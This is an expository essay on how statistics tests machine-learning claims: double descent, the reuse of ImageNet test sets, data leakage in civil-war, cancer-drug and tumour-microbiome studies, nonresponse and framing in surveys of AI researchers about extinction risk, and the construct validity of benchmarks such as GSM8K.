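Statisticians were less successful at predicting how very large models would behave. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warned in their standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, that a model that fits its training data perfectly will typically predict new data poorly. Part of a model's error is **bias**, which is how far its average prediction over many training sets would be from the truth. Another part is **variance**, which is how much its predictions would change from one training set to the next. Extra parameters usually reduce bias but increase variance, so error on new data should fall at first and then rise.

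Breiman's paper already contained an exception, a support vector machine that had separated 7,291 handwritten digits without a mistake. Such a machine looks for the widest gap between two groups. Its predictors were products of up to four of the 256 pixels, about 186 million products in all. It misread only 4.1% of new digits. Cox replied that most statisticians would expect such a perfect separation to be unstable, but he left the question for experiments to settle.

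Experiments contradicted the textbook view that a model flexible enough to memorise its training data will do poorly on new data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels, and a network with about 1.6 million parameters learned them all, which showed that it could memorise arbitrary labels. When they trained it on the true labels, again until it made no mistakes and without the usual safeguards against overfitting, it classified about 86% of new photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

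Two years later Mikhail Belkin and colleagues fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 handwritten digits. The error on new digits first fell and then rose, as in the textbook account. It peaked when the models had just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, then fell to below its earlier minimum as the models grew further. The researchers called this **double descent**. Preetum Nakkiran and others soon found it in modern deep networks, most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong.

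### Why the error comes down again

The simplest example is a linear model. Suppose an outcome depends on *p* unrelated predictors, each following a bell curve with variance 1, plus noise with variance σ². A researcher has *n* observations and chooses the coefficients by least squares. If *p* is larger than *n*, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the **minimum-norm** solution is the one whose squares have the smallest sum. The variance part of the error on a new case is then

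σ²*p* / (*n* − *p* − 1) if *p* < *n* − 1, and σ²*n* / (*p* − *n* − 1) if *p* > *n* + 1.

With 100 observations and 50 parameters, the variance is (50/49)σ², or about 1.02σ². With 90 parameters it is 10σ², and with 99 it is infinite. Some combination of the 99 predictors will hardly vary within the sample, so a little noise can produce very large coefficients. But with 1,000 parameters, the variance is only (100/899)σ², or about 0.11σ². The minimum-norm solution spreads the noise over many small coefficients, whose effects mostly cancel in a new case.

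Bias changes the comparison. It is zero with 50 or 99 parameters, provided the model includes every predictor that matters. When *p* exceeds *n*, the squared bias is (1 − *n*/*p*)*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared true coefficients. With 1,000 parameters it is 0.9*S*, so the model misses most of the signal. This model predicts better than the one with 50 parameters only if *S* is below about 1.01σ², and then ignoring the predictors altogether would work even better. So if every predictor matters equally, the textbook's preference for small models still holds.

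In real data a few strong patterns often matter most. Suppose the outcome is a constant μ plus noise with variance σ², and the model contains a constant and 10,000 useless, weak predictors whose variances add up to 10. A weak predictor needs a large coefficient to have any effect, so the minimum-norm solution relies mainly on the constant. With 100 observations, the constant's coefficient is about 100/110, or 91%, of the sample average. The weak predictors make up the difference and fit all the noise. In a new case they take new values, and their effects nearly cancel. The prediction has a variance of about 0.02σ² and a squared bias of about 0.008μ². This model has 10,001 parameters and matches every observation exactly, yet it predicts almost as well as the sample average.

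The arithmetic of bias and variance was correct. The mistake was to treat the number of parameters as a measure of how much a model can vary, which works for ordinary least squares with fewer parameters than observations. With more parameters than observations, many models can fit the data perfectly, and the result also depends on which one the training method finds. In linear least squares, gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, reaches the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero. Deep networks are harder to analyse, but their training seems to favour simple solutions too. Hastie, who co-wrote the textbook, later helped to work out the theory for linear models.

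### One test set, used for years

Statisticians had another reason to doubt the reported progress, which was that for years researchers tested image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from a collection called ImageNet and kept the ideas that raised the score. Some ideas will raise the score on those particular photographs by luck, which is a multiple-comparisons problem.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of selection. Instead the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same, and each point gained on the old photographs corresponded to slightly more than one on the new. The researchers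 concluded that the new photographs were a little harder.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found that much of this difficulty was a statistical accident. Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old ones by how often people agreed with each label. They had asked only a limited number of people about each photograph, so some photographs passed by luck and were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this reduced the unexplained drop from about 12 points to about 4.

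Arithmetic also suggests that reusing the same test photographs should do limited harm. If 1,000 models are all truly 75% accurate, each one's score on 50,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and the highest score should be only about 0.6 points too high. In theory, a researcher who uses every score to design the next model can inflate the results much more. The textbook warnings cover that worst case, but the people building image classifiers were mostly trying ideas that also worked on other photographs.

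## How does data leakage invalidate machine learning in other sciences?

In **data leakage**, a model in development has information that it would not have in real use, so it looks more accurate than it is. Many scientists who borrowed machine learning for their own subjects let information about the test cases reach their models before the test. This did more harm than reusing test photographs had done in image classification, where the effect was small.

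### Predicting random labels

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a version of the standard demonstration, with 60 randomly labelled cases and 10,000 measurements of pure noise. Using all 60 cases, a researcher picks the measurements that best match the labels, then builds a model from them and tests it by cross-validation. The model gets 56 of the 60 cases right, or 93.3%, although there is nothing to predict. If the researcher instead picks the measurements afresh in each round of cross-validation, without looking at that round's test cases, the model gets 31 right, or 51.7%.

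Among 10,000 random measurements of 60 cases, about ten will have a correlation above 0.41 with the labels by chance. A classifier using one such measurement would sort about 67% of the cases correctly, and one using all ten would sort about 92% correctly. Cross-validation doesn't expose these chance correlations, because the ten measurements were selected using all 60 cases, including those in each test group. Vul and colleagues had found the same circular selection in brain imaging.

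The leak shrinks as the number of cases grows. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a course page, describes a researcher who has data on 200 people and 1,000 random genes and keeps the best 20 genes. It gives the apparent error as 3%, when the true error is 50%. The 3% looks too low, since the same kind of calculation gives about 20%, but even 20% would be badly misleading.

The demonstration is close to a worst case, because real data usually contain some genuine patterns and fewer useless measurements. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effects of various leaks across 2,047 datasets. In 49 datasets with more than one predictor for every ten cases, using all the data to choose the predictors raised the AUC by only 0.018 on average.

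### Eight kinds of leak

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), by two Princeton computer scientists, collects 22 papers that had reported leakage in 17 fields and sorts the leaks into eight types. Four types come from mixing training and test data: having no separate test data, preparing all the data together (for example, when filling in missing values), using all the data to choose predictors, and leaving copies of the same case in both sets. AI developers have a similar problem when test questions appear in a model's training text.

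Another type of leakage is using a predictor that gives away the answer. The remaining three types occur when the test cases differ from the cases researchers want to make claims about. Researchers may train a model on later years and test it on earlier ones, test it on people who also supplied training data, or leave hard cases out of the test, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline cases.

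The 22 papers found leaks in 294 studies. Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a list on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. When they last updated it, in May 2024, it included 41 papers that found leaks in 648 studies across 30 fields.

They regard their survey's total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the studies but not the code. But the total can't show how common leakage is, since the studies aren't a random sample, and a single review of legal research contributed 156 of the 648. The total also depends on which studies count as affected. An earlier version of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted all 62 studies in a review of AI for COVID-19 chest scans, whereas the list now counts 16.

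### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan then looked closely at research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had begun using machine learning for this, with inputs such as national income, and some reported that it did far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 recent papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, and only those four claimed that complex models did better than simpler ones.

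In one of them, from 2016, David Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest. They did not mention that more than 95% of the values in their test data were missing. Seventy of the 90 predictors had no values at all. They filled the gaps with software that used the training and test data together, including whether a war had broken out.

Suppose farm exports in the training data make up 10% of the economy in countries that stay at peace and 20% in those where a war begins. If the figure is missing for a test country, the software will tend to fill in 20% if a war began there and 10% if it didn't. The random forest can then "predict" the war from the 20%.

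Two published critiques of Muchlinski's paper missed this error. Yu Wang, who wrote one of them, reused the filled-in training data and got inflated results, as did Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood. Aaron Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by including as predictors other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress and the length of the war, which had a value only if there was a war. The 2022 version of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper gives the results before and after correction.

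| Paper | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

On Kaufman's data, a rule that repeated the previous year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than the complex model.

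The corrections remove the evidence that complex models predict civil wars much better than simpler ones, but they give less support to the claim that complex models can't. Muchlinski's test data contained only 19 outbreaks of war, so an AUC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the gap between 0.64 and 0.68 is too small to be informative. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves did not endorse testing models on data with so many missing values.

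Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of these errors by reading the papers alone. To find the filled-in values, they needed the code and data but no knowledge of war. Finding Kaufman's leak took a little knowledge of war. Anyone who reads the list of variables can see that a count of current wars reveals the answer, but population and national income look harmless until one considers how war affects them. On those two variables, Kapoor and Narayanan followed the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, who had used the previous year's figures for that reason.

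### Reversed labels at Duke

Other simple mistakes can be just as damaging as leakage. In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported a way to predict which drugs would help a cancer patient. For each drug, they found the genes whose activity differed most between laboratory-grown cancer cells that were sensitive to it and those that resisted it, then built a model to classify patients.

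Researchers at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas wanted to use the Duke team's method, so two specialists in biological data there examined it. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) compares the team's results for the drug doxorubicin with the public data they cited. The team had tested their model on samples from 122 leukaemia patients and reported that 23 were sensitive to the drug and 99 were resistant. But the public data listed 94 as sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 as resistant. This suggested that somebody had swapped the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels, in which case the model would recommend doxorubicin for the patients least likely to benefit from it.

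Potti and a co-author replied that the labels were accurate. Baggerly and Coombes then compared the Duke team's training data, number by number, with public measurements of known cancer cells. One cell type in the "sensitive" group was NCI/ADR-RES. The "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times.

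Baggerly and Coombes needed very little biology to find these errors. They had to know which drugs were related and what the name of a cell type meant, and the rest was counting and matching. Biology may even have made the method seem more credible. A later paper that used it for another drug, cisplatin, pointed out that the chosen genes included some that repair DNA, which is one way cancer cells resist cisplatin. But people can often find a plausible explanation for a long list of genes.

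By 2009, doctors were already using the method to assign treatments in clinical trials. Duke ended the trials in 2010, after a newsletter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in 2011, and in 2015 federal investigators concluded that Potti had included false data in his research.

### Microbes in tumours

A 2020 paper in *Nature* reported that 33 types of cancer had distinctive mixtures of microbes, and that a model could use traces of microbial DNA to tell the cancers apart almost perfectly. Other papers cited it more than 600 times before anyone found its errors, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

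Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, concluded that most of the microbes reported in tumour samples were not there. The original team had looked for microbes by comparing each DNA fragment in the samples with a database of genomes. Most of the DNA was human, and errors in the database caused the software to count millions of human fragments as bacterial.

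Gihawi and colleagues also showed that the team's transformation of the counts gave each cancer its own signature, even for microbes that nobody had detected. Suppose a microbe's count is zero in every sample, so it can't help identify a cancer. If the transformation turns those zeros into 1.2 for breast cancer and 1.3 for lung cancer, a model can separate the two perfectly.

Comparing the raw counts with the transformed ones shows that the zeros have changed, but not necessarily that the change is wrong. Two other researchers, Austin and Korem, argued that such a transformation can reasonably give different values to different zeros. For instance, if a method expresses each count relative to the other microbes in the sample, a zero will get different values in samples with different microbes. Salzberg, one of the critics, answered in *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025) that his team had never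 relied on that point alone.

The human DNA is the more serious problem, and finding it took knowledge of genomics. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* explains that the database included contaminated, unfinished bacterial genomes. It recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples and found that many of the earlier counts were more than 1,000 times too high. Gihawi's group were mostly computational biologists, so they were hardly outsiders. Someone who knew about microbes could also have become suspicious because, as *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* notes, some of the types of microbe that the models relied on had no record of living in people.

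The original team defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, but *Nature* retracted their original paper in 2024. At least a dozen other studies had used its data. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* mentions that a follow-up paper on prognosis and drug response was retracted in 2025. Some tumours may still contain microbes, since other researchers, using different data, have reported bacteria in most pancreatic cancers.

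### Leaks that the code does not show

A critic can spot some leaks without knowing what the columns mean. Choosing predictors before splitting the data, for example, is the same mistake in medicine and political science. Other leaks look normal in the code. One study predicted who would develop high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it, but patients usually take those drugs because a doctor has already diagnosed the condition.

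Such a predictor might appear in the data as a column headed "propranolol", and a critic would have to know what propranolol treats. Doctors also prescribe it to prevent migraines, so for some patients it doesn't reveal the outcome. To judge the column properly, someone would need to find out when and why each patient started taking the drug. Kapoor and Narayanan did not divide this type of leak any further, because which predictors are legitimate depends so much on the problem.

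Even when the code and data are clear, whether there is leakage can depend on how people will use the model. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, 30 people each supply 20 short brain recordings. Ordinary cross-validation gives 97.0% accuracy because recordings from the same person end up in both the training and test sets, so the model can partly recognise the person. If researchers hold back all of one person's recordings at a time, accuracy falls to 71.0%. The lower figure is the right one for diagnosing new patients. But if a device will learn from one person's recordings and then interpret that person's later ones, training on the same person is not a leak.

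### Has practice improved?

Kapoor and Narayanan first proposed a form with 21 questions, in which researchers would explain why their model has no leak. Kapoor then worked on a broader checklist, REFORMS, for any science that uses machine learning as evidence. According to *reforms* (2023), 19 researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences agreed on its 32 questions and the guidelines that go with them. Authors can use it to plan and report a study, and referees to review one. They can decide which items are relevant and don't have to follow the rest. A checklist like this should help a researcher who has forgotten a step. It will help less if neither the authors nor the referees understand machine learning, and nobody can verify the answers without the code.

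Nobody seems to have measured whether leakage has become rarer since then. The running list can't show a trend because it collects faulty studies without sampling sound ones. Past warnings had limited effect. Researchers showed in 2002 that using the full dataset to choose genes badly distorts error rates, yet a decade later *Molecular signatures from omics data* described the literature as "rife" with the mistake. Baygin and colleagues were still explaining it in October 2026.

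*bioLeak* (2026) presents software that looks for data leakage, such as the same person appearing in both training and test data. One of its checks compares a model's score with its score after the labels have been shuffled. In the paper's simulations, this check could also raise a false alarm, because a model that has found a real pattern also scores much better on the true labels.

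## Do surveys of AI researchers meet the standards of survey research?

The statisticians who examined Kinsey's work worried most about who had volunteered. Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem, because most people invited never answer. If those who answer differ from those who don't, the results suffer from **nonresponse bias**. Answers can also change with the wording or format of a question, which is called a **framing effect**. Survey researchers can look for both problems without knowing anything about AI.

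### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known of these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, so the newest figures show what researchers thought in October 2023.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. They often wrote several versions of a question and gave each version to a different random group. If two large groups answer very differently, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

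The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast a year earlier. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that such machines would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. That figure made headlines in January 2024, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might have been biased towards alarm.

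### Seventy years between two wordings

Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

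Nobody knows what causes it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, suggest that people may have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. The respondents had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made full automation seem further away.

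The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents estimated the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 2040 in the first format and 2057 in the second. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the shift can still be real, because the team used the same formats in both years. If a format always makes answers about ten years too late, that error cancels out in a comparison between years. The shift was statistically significant among people who received the first format. The 2023 team invited authors from four more conferences and journals, but authors from the original two answered similarly to the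 full group. The survey is therefore better evidence that opinion moved than that 2047 is the right date.

The questions about extinction were less sensitive to wording, though one result looks illogical. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, but 10% for the chance that this will happen because people could not control AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one. However, different groups answered the two questions, and their answers hardly differed, with 47% giving at least a 10% chance on the broad question and 51% on the narrow one. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, random variation alone would produce a gap of at least four points about 9%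 of the time.

### Who did not answer?

The size of nonresponse bias depends on two things:

bias = (share who did not respond) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average).

If respondents are ten points more likely than nonrespondents to hold some view, a survey with a 15% response rate overstates how common the view is by 8.5 points. With a 4% response rate, the error is 9.6 points, only slightly larger. The size of the error therefore depends mainly on how much respondents and nonrespondents differ, and it is hard to judge from a low response rate alone.

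Respondents would not have to differ much from nonrespondents to change the 5% median. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Suppose only half of all invited researchers would have done so. If 17.4% of that half and 12.6% of the other half responded, the overall response rate would be 15% and the survey result would still be 58%. With a slightly bigger difference in response rates, the true median could be below 5%.

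Grace answered the critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about those impacts only "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

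This is strong evidence that the result did not come from a high response rate among people already worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about researchers who ignored the invitation because they found the subject silly, since they are missing from the subgroup too. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of nonrespondents might stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. At 10%, they would make up only 8.5% of the people invited. Even if all of them would have given less than 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, 53% of the total would still give at least 5%, and the median would not fall. It would fall if about 16% of nonrespondents were dismissive in this way.

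A 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, which Grace and colleagues also cite, had a response rate of 20% and found a median probability of only 2% for extremely bad outcomes. The exact figure of 5% is therefore fairly uncertain, but the finding that many AI researchers consider such outcomes a serious possibility is much more robust.

People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group, so the number probably reflects little expert knowledge.

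### A second survey and its response rates

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, disliked the idea of asking researchers for forecasts at all. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reports a survey from the summer of 2024. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to the online archive arXiv since 2020 and invited 99,516 of them at random, without offering payment.

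They give their response rate as 7.6%, while Grace gives it as 4%. Both figures come from the same counts.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote an answer about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The 7.6% counts everyone who started, and the 4% counts only those whose answers the team analysed. The team left out about a fifth of the completed questionnaires because the respondents had not ticked "yes" on a consent form. Grace compares the 4% with her own survey's 15%, but that 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question. It is fairer to compare the shares of invited people who reached the end, which were 14% for her survey and 5.3% for UCL's. By that measure, her response rate was about 2.6 times UCL's, rather than nearly four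 times.

Grace's team also did more to check for bias. They looked up the backgrounds of many nonrespondents and found, for example, that women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general. Women also expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and those who did respond had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to answer, but they report no comparison of respondents with nonrespondents.

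### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the answers and assigned each one up to three of 51 categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

The 3% is a share of people and the 5% in Grace's survey is a probability, so neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose each of 100 researchers gives a 5% chance of extinction, but 97 worry more about something already happening, such as deepfakes. Grace would find a median of 5%, and the UCL team would find that 3% named extinction. Now suppose three are certain of extinction and the other 97 think it impossible. The UCL figure would again be 3%, but Grace's median would be zero.

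The 3% also depends on how the team categorized answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although Grace's question combined extinction with severe disempowerment. The three categories total at most 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. That would still be a small minority, but almost any single worry looks rare when answers are split into 51 categories.

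The UCL team's article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The subtitle overstates the result, because a question about researchers' greatest worry can't show how many are also concerned about an existential threat.

Where the surveys overlap, they mostly agree. In both, researchers ranked more familiar harms above runaway AI. In 2023 Grace's team asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked well below it.

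### Asking experts for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. The second objection is hard to defend, because Grace's team published the spread of answers as well as the medians, and the spread was very wide. Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

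The first complaint is stronger. Whether AI will lead to human extinction is what Ballantyne would call a hybridized question, because the answer depends on politics, economics and military decisions as well as on computer science. An AI researcher has only part of the knowledge needed to answer it, and perhaps nobody has the rest. Grace largely accepts this and says the forecasts are probably not very reliable. She still defends them because the survey disproved the old claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, and because governments have to act on some guess about the future and may as well know what informed people guess.

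Her first point is about what researchers believe, so it holds even if every forecast is worthless. Her second point depends on the researchers knowing something useful, which a survey of their opinions can't establish.

The UCL team did ask about the future. They asked whether "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", without defining AGI, and 51% agreed. They nevertheless conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and not as a potential superintelligence. Respondents may have had very different ideas of AGI in mind, but the result fits poorly with that conclusion.

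### Percentages or odds

People may also be bad at expressing small chances as percentages. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million.

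Grace doubts that this affects her survey much. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. If some of the zeros and ones stand for tiny fractions, correcting them would not change the median. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave slightly higher numbers than the others, even though they had had more time to notice any exaggeration.

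These are reasonable replies, but the first assumes that people already have a number in mind when they read the question. The gaps between 2047 and 2116, and between 17 and 34 years, suggest that many make one up on the spot. The college graduates may also have been reacting to the examples, the odds format or both. AI researchers use probabilities at work and might be less easily swayed. Organisers could test this by giving a random half of respondents the odds version.

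A different format problem came up in 2025 in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of the same experts. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each as the best description. They then reported the answers as the chances of the three scenarios. Critics objected that the expected share of the panel choosing a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. An expert who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" will answer 25% for "rapid", while seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Anyone could see this problem from the wording. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, so people who expected less had nothing to choose, but judging that complaint takes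 some knowledge of AI.

### Do the organisers' interests matter?

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Grace's survey, and the UCL team describe her organisation as focused on existential risk. Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on paying respondents, which reduces bias, while trying to create bias. In 2022 she sent invitations under several logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates were similar across logos, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

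Organisers can influence a survey through their choice of questions. Grace's team asked about extinction, which produced the headlines. The UCL researchers, who want more public dialogue about AI, asked a question that let respondents raise everyday harms. Neither choice makes the answers false. Grace's team published their questions and anonymised data, so critics can examine those instead of guessing at motives.

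### Are the respondents right?

A survey can be excellent by these standards and still report mistaken beliefs. A response rate of 15%, or even 100%, only helps to establish what the profession thinks. Survey methodologists can go a little further when answers contradict each other. If doing every task and doing every job amount to the same thing, forecasts of 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second cannot both be good. But the contradiction does not show which date is worse, or whether both are wrong.

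Later events sometimes show whether a forecast was right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, did worse.

That record concerns what AI can do, and it doesn't show whether a 5% chance of extinction is too high or too low. Experts also disagree with each other, so they can't all be right. In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% and another quarter only 30%.

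Organisers can at least ask questions whose answers can be scored. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts the prediction "AGI 2027" in an investor's annual report, which does not define AGI, with a question the panel answered in spring 2026. The panel's organisers defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median date was 2050, close to the 2047 in Grace's survey, but the definitions and respondents differ, so the similar dates do not show that opinion stayed the same.

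The same caution applies to newer surveys about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster. Researchers may well have become more worried since then, but the 2023 survey didn't offer "stop" as an option, so some of the change could come from the wording.

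## Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Developers can test what AI can do with a **benchmark**, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model gets a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Developers often treat a high score as a sign of a broader ability, such as mathematical reasoning. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, where a score may not reflect the trait it is meant to measure.

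### Construct validity

A construct is a quality, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to judge it, using an imagined test whose scores correlate 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but ambitious students might sweat too. Anxiety becomes a more likely explanation if high scorers also seem tense to their friends and patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other people. If scores are unrelated to students' career aims, that is evidence against ambition.

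Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in a test's scores the construct explains, and did not think researchers could declare a test valid once and for all. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.4 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.4², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity.

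Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence, which apply to GSM8K as follows.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | For GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions represent the whole skill | Word problems cover arithmetic but not geometry or proofs |
| Predictive | Scores predict performance that matters | High scorers should make fewer mistakes in real accounts |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same skill | Models should rank similarly on other maths benchmarks |
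| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other skills | Scores should track other maths scores better than history scores |

Studying test-takers' mistakes also helps show what a test measures. If students often misread the questions in a maths test, a low score may reflect poor reading. GSM8K's creators said that its difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They also gave their model a calculator, so its score isn't comparable with the score of a model without one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school arithmetic, but find its link to logical reasoning in general less clear.

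### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how well other benchmarks for language models meet these standards. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for terms such as "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189. A language model screened these and kept 522. Twenty-nine experts then accepted 445 of the 522 and answered a standard list of questions about each.

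About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. More than a quarter took at least some questions from whatever source was convenient, which can distort the results. If a benchmark reuses questions from a school competition that bans calculators, the numbers will suit mental arithmetic, and the benchmark won't test how well a model handles larger numbers.

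The review's own measurements also have limits. Two experts independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that is agreement about 76% of the time. They probably agreed more often about whether a paper had error bars than about whether a definition was contested, so the 16.0% is likely to be more reliable than the 47.8%. The review also judged only what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never explained why.

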